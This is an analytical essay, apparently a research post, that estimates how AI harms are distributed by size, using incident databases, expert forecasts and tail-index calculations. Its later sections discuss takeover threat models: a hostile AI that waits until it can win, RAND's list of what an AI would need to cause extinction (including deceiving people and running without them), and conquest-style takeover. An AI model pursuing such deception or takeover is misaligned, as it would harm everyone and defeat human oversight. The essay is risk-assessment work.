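People don't agree much better. In a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers rated the same ten incidents, and their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models matched the ratings the reviewers finally agreed on at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The models are therefore about as good as people at this task, but the ratings are still imprecise.

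Severe incidents seem to be getting more common. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that incidents with moderate or high ratings in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. But *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) gives a growth rate of 50% a year for all reported incidents at the time. The severe share therefore rose by about a third, and some of that increase could come from journalists paying more attention to AI.

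### What "concentrated" harm means

Giudici and colleagues ranked kinds of harm by how concentrated they are, with environmental and infrastructure harm first and malicious content, such as deepfakes and incitement, last.

The main index behind this ranking measures how unevenly incidents are spread over the five severity levels, not how severe they are. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental harm scored 0.461 because almost every incident was rated negligible. Malicious content scored lower because more of its incidents were serious.

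Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index value doesn't mean greater severity, but they suggest that the index could help set priorities. Anyone who set priorities by the index alone would start with the kinds of harm that AI has hardly caused so far.

The study also includes a score that does rise with severity. Its formula is equivalent to adding 0.5 to the average rating and dividing the result by six, so the averages can be recovered from the published scores. For direct harm, the average is 1.65 for malicious content, 1.34 for financial loss and 1.00 for environmental damage. The score was meant to avoid treating the steps between levels as equal, but averaging the ratings treats them as equal.

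### Crashes in the press and crashes on the road

Of the 75 self-driving incidents, 33 were rated negligible, 39 minor, 3 substantial and none severe, so 96% fell in the lowest two levels. But the ratings come from a field meant for national-security impact and are a poor measure of injuries. Known fatal crashes, including a Tesla crash in 2016 and an Uber crash in 2018, did not lead to any severe ratings. One of the three substantial incidents concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software. On the MIT survey's scale for physical harm, a single death would be level 3.

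Abraham and colleagues focused less on severity than on whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or established. To judge this, they used methods from disease surveillance, which has to work with late and incomplete reports. They could check their results in California, because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days.

The press record hardly matched the official one. The correlation between their monthly counts was 0.12, and a month fell in the same phase in both records 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance. When Cruise suspended its robotaxi service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, incidents in the press record rose while Cruise's collisions fell to almost none.

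Abraham and colleagues also weighted incidents by severity, giving 1 point to negligible incidents, 3 to minor, 10 to substantial and 50 to severe. The number of incidents showed no trend, but the weighted total rose slightly (p = 0.078). Three substantial incidents account for a sixth of all points, so the trend depends heavily on how many points a substantial incident gets.

Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a dented bumper, so severe incidents probably make up a larger share of the database than of all incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points to a similar problem in aviation, where NASA says its voluntary safety reports can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

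Counting articles wouldn't solve this, because the number of articles measures how much attention an incident got. The 2018 Uber crash, for example, got a great deal of attention for a single death. Most incidents also get few articles. The database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four each, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that even relatively large incidents rarely have more than 40 or 50.

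### How badly chatbots get things wrong

Researchers can also test models directly instead of relying on press reports. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) tested 21 language models whose weights anyone can download, using 10,000 questions for each. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention) in steps of 0.5, and three people checked a sample of 519.

Models with the same error rate could differ a lot in how severe their errors were. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 59% of questions wrong. In the upper part of the severity scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B.

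Wang then fitted five types of curve to each model's errors. A stretched exponential, which adds a parameter to the ordinary exponential, fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, and an ordinary exponential for the other four. No model's errors followed a clean power law. Wang describes the errors of the 17 non-exponential models as heavy-tailed, but a stretched exponential can also fall faster than an ordinary one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the tail is heavy.

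The result also depends on how much harm each point of severity represents. If each additional point meant ten times as much harm, an exponential curve in the score would be a power law in harm. On that assumption, the tail index would be about 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B, at least up to the maximum score of 4. Nobody has measured how much harm a point represents, and it must vary with how people use the answer, since an invented court ruling does no damage if the lawyer checks it.

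Another of Wang's tests gives reason for caution about predicting disasters from small failures. Wang used errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard ones. The forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four of the 21 models, and too low for the other 17. The harder questions made errors of every severity more common.

Another test is relevant to the MIT tracker, which has only five levels. When Wang merged the nine possible scores into five levels, the models' ranking by tail shape hardly resembled the original (a rank correlation of 0.16).

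### The largest harms so far

Whether AI has already caused a very large disaster depends on what counts as AI, and on how much of the blame it deserves.

| Event | Deaths or losses | Why AI's role is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | 1 death | The safety driver wasn't watching the road |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019 | 346 deaths | The flight software followed fixed rules, and a sensor failed |
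| Attacks on the Rohingya, Myanmar, 2017 | About 10,000 deaths or more | Facebook's algorithms spread hatred, but soldiers did the killing |
| War in Gaza, from 2023 | Tens of thousands of deaths | Israel reportedly used AI to find targets, but says that people make the decisions |
| US "flash crash", 2010 | Nearly $1 trillion in share value, mostly recovered the same day | Trading programs and human traders both played a part |

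For the four deadly events, the higher the death toll, the harder it is to say how many people would have lived without the AI. The 346 deaths in the Boeing crashes are a firm count, but many people wouldn't call the software AI. Nobody has a firm count of the deaths in Gaza that would not have happened without AI targeting. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes the Gaza case among ten used to test rules for reporting serious incidents, but its procedure discards the case because it is military.

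Harm spread thinly over many people is even harder to record. Gomez and colleagues report that users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, without the consent of the people shown. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show signs of a possible mental-health crisis. The estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused the crises, although there are reports of hospital admissions and deaths.

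Gomez and colleagues found that neither case reached level 4 in any single category. They also rated the images, taken together, at level 4 or 5, so the rating depends heavily on what counts as one incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* says its scale misses harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs. AI could therefore do enormous damage in total even if almost every incident in the database were small.

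### What 1,600 incidents can rule out

No recorded AI incident has killed a million people. That puts a limit on how common such incidents can be. If a share p of incidents were that deadly, the chance of seeing none in n independent incidents would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

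because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,600 incidents, the bound is about 0.19%, or 1 in 530.

The AI Incident Database is growing by about 600 incidents a year, so even an upper limit of 1 in 530 incidents would allow roughly one disaster with a million deaths every year. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require three million recorded incidents without such a disaster, which would take 5,000 years at the present pace.

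A thin-tailed forecast and a two-peaked one can therefore fit the record almost equally well. Suppose the thin-tailed forecast is that no AI incident will ever kill a million people, and the two-peaked forecast is that one incident in 10,000 will kill everyone. A run of 1,600 incidents without such a disaster is certain if the first forecast is right and has an 85% chance if the second is. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should now give the thin-tailed forecast a 54% probability. But at 600 incidents a year, the two-peaked forecast implies a 6% annual chance of extinction.

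The record is more useful for testing smooth, heavy tails, because these predict mid-sized disasters as well as huge ones. Suppose it contained 100 independent incidents that each killed at least one person. With a tail index of 0.5, roughly as heavy as the tail for wars, about one in 32 would kill a thousand people or more, and the chance of seeing none that large would be only 4%. With an index of 1, which means a somewhat thinner tail, that chance would be 90%. Seeing none would therefore be good evidence against the heavier tail but only weak evidence against the thinner one. If Myanmar and Gaza count as AI incidents, though, the record already contains disasters of that size.

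The 3/n bound also holds only if incidents are independent and future ones resemble past ones. Many entries describe the same kinds of scam or the same few models. If the 1,600 incidents gave only as much information as 100 independent ones, the bound would rise to 3%.

The assumption about the future is harder to defend, because most of the systems in the database couldn't have killed a million people however badly they failed. The database also wouldn't include a hostile AI that was waiting until it could win.

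## What do forecasters' numbers imply about the shape?

The incident record is too short to show how often AI will kill a million people, so estimates for disasters of that size have to come from judgement. Most surveys cover only one size of harm, usually extinction. In a few, the same people give estimates for two or more sizes, which provides enough points on an exceedance curve to calculate a slope.

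### From fifty deaths to 800 million

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), and members of the public. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

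The experts also estimated the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills over a tenth of humanity, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
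| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get a slope from these figures, we first have to turn probabilities into expected numbers of events, because a 62% chance of at least one event leaves room for two or three. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance P of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. Rearranging gives

λ = −ln(1 − P)

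A probability of 62% corresponds to 0.97 events by 2050, or about one every 25 years. The 5% and 1% chances of catastrophe correspond to 0.051 and 0.010 events. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 16 million times as many as 50. With rapid progress, the tail index a therefore satisfies

0.97 × 16,000,000⁻ᵃ = 0.051

which gives an index of 0.18. With slow progress it is 0.28. At those values, an AI disaster has a 67% or 53% chance of growing tenfold, compared with 30% for wars between states.

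That difference has a large effect over seven factors of ten in size. Someone who accepted the panel's 62% but used the tail index for wars would put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 0.015%. With the same index, a 5% chance of catastrophe would imply about 340 AI events with at least 50 deaths by 2050, or fourteen a year. Even the 1% chance for slow progress would imply 66.

The panel's answers about timing are roughly consistent with a steady rate. The experts gave a 50% chance that a major harm event, if one happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. A steady rate of one event every 25 years would give about 50% and 30%. Repeating the calculation for 2030 instead of 2050 gives an index of 0.17 with rapid progress and 0.33 with slow progress, so the flat slope doesn't depend on the choice of year.

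Several features of the questions could distort the slope. One is that an event can qualify by doing $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, and the causes that forecasters mentioned most often were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. If half of the qualifying events killed fewer than 50 people, the index for deaths alone would be 0.14 or 0.23, which would make the curve even flatter.

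The 62% also isn't conditional on either speed of AI progress, whereas the catastrophe figures are. A major event is presumably more likely if AI improves rapidly. If the experts would have put its probability at 90% in that case, the index would rise from 0.18 to 0.23.

The panel's figure also seems to leave out the disputed cases from the past decade. If the Boeing crashes, the attacks on the Rohingya and the war in Gaza all counted as AI-driven, there would have been three such events since 2017, about eight times the rate the experts expect in future. At that higher rate, the index would be 0.31 with rapid progress and 0.40 with slow progress.

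The two figures are also separate medians, so they may not match any one expert's forecast. Suppose one expert gave a major event a 90% chance and a catastrophe 0.1%, a second gave 62% and 10%, and a third gave 20% and 5%. The medians would be 62% and 5%, but no expert gave that pair. Calculating the index for each expert and then averaging the results could give a figure quite different from 0.18.

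None of the first three corrections raises the index to 0.53, the figure for wars. But the calculation also assumes that the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes between the two points, and the panel's figures can't confirm that. The table compares two forecasts that both match the panel's answers for rapid progress. The first is a single power law with an index of 0.18. The second combines ordinary AI disasters, which follow a power law with the same index as wars, and a separate 5% chance of a takeover that kills nearly everyone.

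| Chance by 2050 of at least | One flat power law | War-like disasters plus takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 deaths | 43% | 21% |
| 1 million deaths | 15% | 5.5% |
| 800 million deaths | 5% | 5% |

The chance of a disaster that kills between a million and 800 million people is 11% in the first forecast and 0.5% in the second. A question about a million deaths would distinguish the two forecasts, but the panel's two questions can't. We would therefore expect a very low index between two distant points if some of the experts had an all-or-nothing takeover in mind.

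The panel's other answers suggest that faster progress would increase the largest harms more than routine ones. The experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, which is 52% more. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, and the chance of one by 2030 more than twelve times higher. The comparison is only suggestive, because cybercrime includes plenty of theft that doesn't need AI, which would dilute any effect of AI progress.

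### A hundred points over five levels

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts for a whole distribution instead of a single probability. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own answers (the Delphi method). Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, out of a list of 24.

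For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that might occur by 2030. On this scale, described earlier, 1 to 99 deaths are level 3 ("substantial"), larger tolls up to a million are level 4 ("severe") and anything above that is level 5 ("catastrophic"). The scale also covers other kinds of harm, including harm to infrastructure, privacy and democracy. If a risk could cause several kinds, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level any of them reached. One version of the question assumed that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risk.

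The experts put substantial weight on both the middle and the top of the scale. A minimum for the middle follows from the average rating m and the share c given to the top level. The combined share of levels 3 and 4 is smallest when all the other points outside the top level are on level 2, and when level 4 has all the points in the middle. Solving for that case gives

middle share ≥ (m − 2 − 3c) / 2

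| Risk | Average rating | Catastrophic | Least possible share for levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 42% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 43% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 50% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 47% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 53% |

For each of these five risks, the two middle levels together are at least roughly twice as probable as the top one. The levels are too wide for this to be strong evidence against an all-or-nothing distribution. "Severe" runs from a hundred deaths to a million, and "catastrophic" runs from a million to everyone. Someone who expects either a few hundred deaths or extinction, with nothing in between, could have given the same answers as someone who expects harm at every size.

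The average answers suggest a flat curve. For dangerous capabilities, between 6% and 54% of the points are on level 4, and the chance of harm at level 4 or above is between 27% and 76%. If the levels measured only deaths, the tail index from a hundred deaths to a million would be between 0.03 and 0.19. That range includes the panel's 0.18 for rapid progress, although the two studies used different people and questions.

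But the levels also measure harms other than deaths. A global collapse of democracy or $100 billion in losses counts as catastrophic too. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts' answers don't support that claim, because someone who expected a financial disaster with no deaths would have put points on the same level. Probably few of them thought false information had a 12.8% chance of killing over a million people in five years.

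Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. In a pilot, they set the threshold for catastrophic losses at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some existing risks cost more than $10 billion a year. The severe level still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels.

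Some experts' comments show that they added up many small harms instead of imagining one disaster. One doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years, which is the top level, without any single large event. Another gave no points to "negligible" harm from the devaluation of human work because unemployed software graduates had already lost more than $10,000. A third argued that dangerous capabilities had already caused severe harm, because AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the Russia-Ukraine war.

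A few comments address the shape directly. One expert expected many narrow AI agents over the next five years, each pursuing a goal such as maximising profit or running a power grid, and each causing smaller economic and social damage when it went wrong. For this reason, the expert gave a more spread-out forecast than they would have for a single superintelligence, which could have "a more binary outcome".

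The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies would take practical, affordable precautions. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm then fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers or states. But they still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These figures can't be added up to give the chance of at least one AI catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if the same event would count under all 18.

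### From global catastrophe to extinction

Neither study reports the escalation probability from a global catastrophe to extinction, but we can estimate it from two older sets of forecasts. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters debated the largest risks of the century. The median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from AI. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives an escalation probability of 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

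Metaculus users can forecast the escalation probability directly. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would reduce the human population by at least 95%. The equivalent forecast for a nuclear catastrophe, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), was 5%. The earlier Metaculus rows in the table come from forecasts that gave more weight to users with better track records.

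| Forecast | Global catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction, or at least 95% killed | Escalation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: tournament experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI: tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI: Metaculus, June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| AI: Metaculus, September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| AI: Metaculus, November 2025 | | | 30% |
| Engineered diseases: Metaculus, September 2023 | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |
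| Nuclear war: Metaculus, September 2023 | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Nuclear war: Metaculus, November 2025 | | | 5% |

In all of these forecasts, an AI catastrophe is much more likely than a nuclear war or an engineered disease to kill almost everyone. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasters thought AI was only about twice as likely as nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, but more than fifty times as likely to kill 95%. The gap has since narrowed. Some of the fall from 55% to 30% may come from the change in how the forecasts were weighted, so it isn't clear how many people changed their minds.

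The high figures for AI are possible without a separate peak at extinction. With a tail index of 0.6, similar to those for wars and epidemics, a disaster that has killed a tenth of humanity has a 26% chance of killing 95% if it doesn't weaken as the number of survivors falls. The recent figures of 18% to 30% are close to that. If the disaster does weaken, the chance is 13%, and if something prevents every disaster powerful enough to kill more people than exist, it is 1%. The figures for nuclear war and engineered diseases are between 1% and 13%, which suggests that forecasters expect both hazards to weaken before they reach the last survivors.

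Most forecasters don't share Dickens's view that a catastrophe which kills a tenth of humanity has a 98% chance of killing everyone. The tournament's experts gave a 9% chance to an AI catastrophe that leaves survivors, three times the chance they gave to extinction. Any gap in their forecasts must lie lower, between 50 deaths and 800 million, where the 2026 panel's curve is unusually flat.

Some members of the 2026 panel doubted that AI would reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Others presumably thought too few smaller disasters would happen, or the rules would come too late. We can't tell from a median how many people held each view.

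### How averages create and hide peaks

The average of several people's forecasts can have two peaks even if each forecast has only one. If half of a panel is certain that AI will kill about a hundred people and the other half is certain that it will kill everyone, the average looks all-or-nothing, although each member expects only one outcome.

The reverse can also happen. For example, four forecasters might each put 80% on fewer than a hundred deaths. The first puts the other 20% on a disaster with about 10,000 deaths, the second on one with a million, the third on one with 100 million, and the fourth on extinction. Each forecast has a wide gap between its two outcomes, but the average puts 5% on each of the four disasters, which looks like a long, level tail on a logarithmic scale.

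The same problem affects the MIT study, because it averages the points from all the experts who rated a risk. The average for catastrophe is 20% if every expert puts 20 points on it, but also if one expert in five puts all 100 points there and the others put none. Saeri and colleagues interpret the spread over the middle and top levels as uncertainty about how large the harm will be, not about whether it will happen. But they also report that the experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic harm. The average therefore combines each expert's uncertainty with disagreement between experts, and these have very different implications for the shape.

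Taking the median can remove a peak altogether. If 60 experts give extinction a 0.1% chance and 40 give it 30%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 12%. The panel's 5% is a median, so a minority could have given much higher figures without affecting it. The MIT study's 21.5% is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

The choice matters even more for an escalation probability. Suppose nine forecasters each give AI a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe and think that 10% of catastrophes would lead to extinction. A tenth forecaster gives catastrophe a 50% chance and thinks that 98% of catastrophes would lead to extinction. If someone asked all ten for the escalation probability, the median answer would be 10% and the mean would be 19%.

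If a reader trusts all ten forecasters equally and averages their forecasts of the events themselves, the chance of catastrophe is 5.9% and the chance of extinction is 5.0%, so the escalation probability is 85%. It is this high because most of the chance of catastrophe comes from the pessimist's forecast. A catastrophe would be strong evidence that the pessimist had been right about AI, and the reader should then give much more weight to the pessimist's view of what comes next.

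The table's 18% to 30% could therefore come from either of two very different groups. All the forecasters might think an AI catastrophe has roughly a one-in-four chance of killing nearly everyone. Or most might think extinction very unlikely even after a catastrophe, while a few expect total takeover and account for most of the probability. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to publish each person's answers to both questions, not just a single figure for the whole group.

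### Can anyone forecast this?

Small prediction markets can produce prices that don't fit any distribution, such as the 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000 mentioned earlier. If the 55% was right, a power law with the panel's index of 0.18 would make the chance of at least 10,000 deaths about 41%, and an index of 0.53 would make it 21%. An error of 15 points in one market would be enough to make even a very flat curve appear to rise, so markets this small are poor evidence about the slope.

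The Metaculus questions had more forecasters, 309 for AI and 196 for nuclear war, but the scoring system gives them little reason to be accurate. The AI question opened in January 2019 and is due to be settled in June 2101, when almost none of them will be alive. If no AI catastrophe happens, there will be no outcome to compare with the 30%. If one does kill 95% of humanity, hardly anyone will be left to collect points for predicting it. Forecasters can still answer honestly without that incentive.

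Different groups of experts also give answers that are hard to reconcile. The 2026 panel gave roughly a 15% chance (a quarter of 62%) to any AI event by 2031 that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. Experts in the MIT study gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, which they would have to do by killing over a million people if deaths were the only measure. These estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because the MIT experts counted more kinds of harm and could add up losses over five years. The MIT experts may also be more worried than most, because they specialise in AI risk and some of them nominated themselves.

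Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, compared with their panel's 21.5%. They explain the difference by the size of the harm, since the tournaments asked about roughly 800 million deaths and the study's scale starts at one million. For size to account for the whole difference, the tail index between those two sizes would have to be between 0.63 and 1.17. Those values are ordinary for wars and other past disasters but far above the panel's 0.18. With the panel's index, the difference in size would reduce the probability only about threefold, and the rest of the gap would have to come from differences in the questions and the people who answered them.

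Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the more fundamental objection in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from the records of millions of similar drivers, and astronomers can work out the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no comparable record or theory for extinction caused by AI, so a forecaster's estimate is only a personal judgement expressed as a number.

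A good record on other questions doesn't remove this problem. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is a hundred times too high, but on average it worsens the score by only about 0.0001. Saying 55% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.0025, or 25 times as much. Someone could therefore exaggerate every tiny probability and still become a superforecaster.

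This kind of exaggeration would make the curve look flatter than it is. If people estimated the chance of a 50-death event accurately but inflated the chance of a global catastrophe from 0.015% to 1%, the tail index would appear to fall from 0.53 to 0.28, which is the panel's figure for slow progress. The median expert answered 0.08% for 2030, so the panel was willing to use very small numbers. The flat curve therefore isn't simply the result of rounding up to 1%, although the small numbers could still be wrong.

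Narayanan and Kapoor's objection weakens any attempt to settle the dispute by counting experts, especially if most of them got their numbers from the same few arguments. It doesn't affect the takeover argument, which rests on reasons rather than a survey. The forecasters' numbers also go out of date quickly. The MIT study and the 2026 panel both finished collecting answers before July, when the break-in at Hugging Face became news.

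Forecasts of smaller disasters are easier to check, since people will be alive to see the results. But by the panel's figures, there is a 69% chance that no AI event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2035. Nine years without such an event would therefore barely count against the panel's forecast, even for these smaller disasters, where evidence should arrive first.

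## Are intermediate catastrophes more likely than extinction?

A disaster that kills everyone also kills at least a million people, so a disaster with at least a million deaths can't be less likely than extinction. The two sides disagree about whether a disaster that kills at least a million people but leaves survivors is more likely than extinction.

Forecasts of large death tolls often don't separate intermediate catastrophes from extinction. In 2024, members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Their answers ranged from 1% to 40%, and the group combined them into 10%. That figure includes the chance of extinction. It also overlaps with the group's 12% estimate for a third world war, because a war in which an army used a biological weapon invented by AI would count towards both.

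One forecaster showed some working. They gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and gave a million AI deaths a 70% chance if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40

The 12% covers AI-powered war and misuse without superintelligence, which would probably leave survivors. The 28% covers takeovers as well as wars and misuse. Extinction is therefore more likely than a catastrophe with survivors only if it accounts for more than 20 of those 28 percentage points, and the forecaster didn't say how many it accounts for.

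There is a simple general test. If S(m) is the chance of at least a million deaths and S(E) is the chance of extinction, the chance of a disaster in between is S(m) − S(E). That is larger than S(E) exactly when

S(E) / S(m) < 1/2

Intermediate catastrophes are more likely than extinction if the escalation probability from a million deaths to extinction is below one half. Almost any power law meets this condition. Eight billion is 8,000 times a million, so the escalation probability is 8,000⁻ᵃ, which is below one half for every tail index a above 0.08. Even the very flat tail implied by the 2026 expert panel, with an index of 0.18, gives an escalation probability of 20%, or four intermediate catastrophes for each extinction. Extinction can be more likely only if some separate process adds a peak there.

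### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025, a team at the American research organisation RAND studied whether an AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether one would try to.

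Launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would not be enough for an AI to cause human extinction. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100%, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to kill them in some other way. Greenhouse gases seem more dangerous. A few hundred megatons of the most powerful ones, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

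RAND's conclusions varied more by method than the article's summary that extinction would be "very hard" suggests. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team found no plausible nuclear route to extinction, could not rule out the pathogens, and accepted the gases as a true extinction threat, although it was unclear what AI would add. Testing each method separately also makes extinction look harder to cause. The report recognises that a capable attacker might combine them, for instance by releasing a pathogen and then launching nuclear weapons at any remaining population centres.

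According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without them. Without the last of these, an attack would stop before it killed everyone. The Sociable describes a scenario in which drones spray the population with a virus, and so many people die that the infrastructure the AI depends on shuts down while some people are still alive.

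RAND found that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This matters more to the comparison with intermediate catastrophes than how difficult any one method would be. Accidents, misuse and war can kill millions of people without anyone trying to cause extinction. An army usually stops when its enemy surrenders, and a faulty control system doesn't hunt down survivors. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces six routes to harm on the scale of several million deaths. Four of them don't involve loss of control over AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental damage and conflict between states. The weapons route runs from a capable model to the release of a weapons agent to mass injury and death, with no further step in which the survivors are killed.

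A terrorist group that wanted everyone dead would be an exception, and so would a hostile AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, thinks RAND misunderstood how a hostile AI would proceed. It argues in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors usually kill enough people to end resistance, rather than everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150. An AI that won control this way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

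Dutch soldiers had already died in several days of fighting, so the ratio of about one death per 8,000 inhabitants is too low even for that case. Applied to the whole world without correction, it gives about a million deaths. The reply is a good objection to RAND's optimism, because control may be much easier to achieve than extinction. But it also describes a takeover that begins as an intermediate catastrophe. Whether that takeover belongs in the middle of the distribution or at the end depends on what the AI does after it wins and when the deaths are counted.

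### Three barriers in a row

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages. A hazard first has to get past prevention and cause a catastrophe. It then has to grow into a global catastrophe despite people's response, and finally it has to defeat humanity's resilience by reaching everyone or by making long-term survival impossible. If c is the chance of passing the first barrier, g the chance of passing the second after the first, and e the chance of passing the third after the second, the probability of extinction is

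p = c × g × e

For a rough calculation, suppose that passing the first barrier means killing a million people. Extinction then has probability cge, and a catastrophe that stops short of it has probability c(1 − ge). The number of intermediate catastrophes for each extinction is

(1 − ge) / (ge)

Better prevention makes both outcomes rarer in the same proportion, so for a single hazard only g and e determine which is more likely. Extinction is more likely if ge is above one half, which requires both barriers to fail more often than not. If the barriers are equally strong, each has to fail at least 71% of the time. The values below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the hazard.

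| Hazard | Becomes global (g) | Then kills everyone (e) | Intermediate catastrophes per extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | 10% | 1% | 999 |
| Two even chances | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Hostile AI that can win | 90% | 90% | 0.23 |

The hostile AI does so well because getting past the last two barriers takes much the same abilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that most hazards would reach everyone only by extraordinary luck, unless they were already everywhere, like a toxin in the atmosphere, or travelled with people, like a disease. A deliberate attacker doesn't need luck, since it can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. An AI able to defeat the world's governments would probably be good at finding shelters as well.

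Suppose that of every 1,000 catastrophes, 900 are accidents or misuse and 100 come from a hostile AI. With the values in the table, 90 from each group become global. Among these, a hostile AI kills everyone in 81 cases, and accidents or misuse do so in fewer than one. In total, about 82 of the 1,000 catastrophes, or 8.2%, cause extinction.

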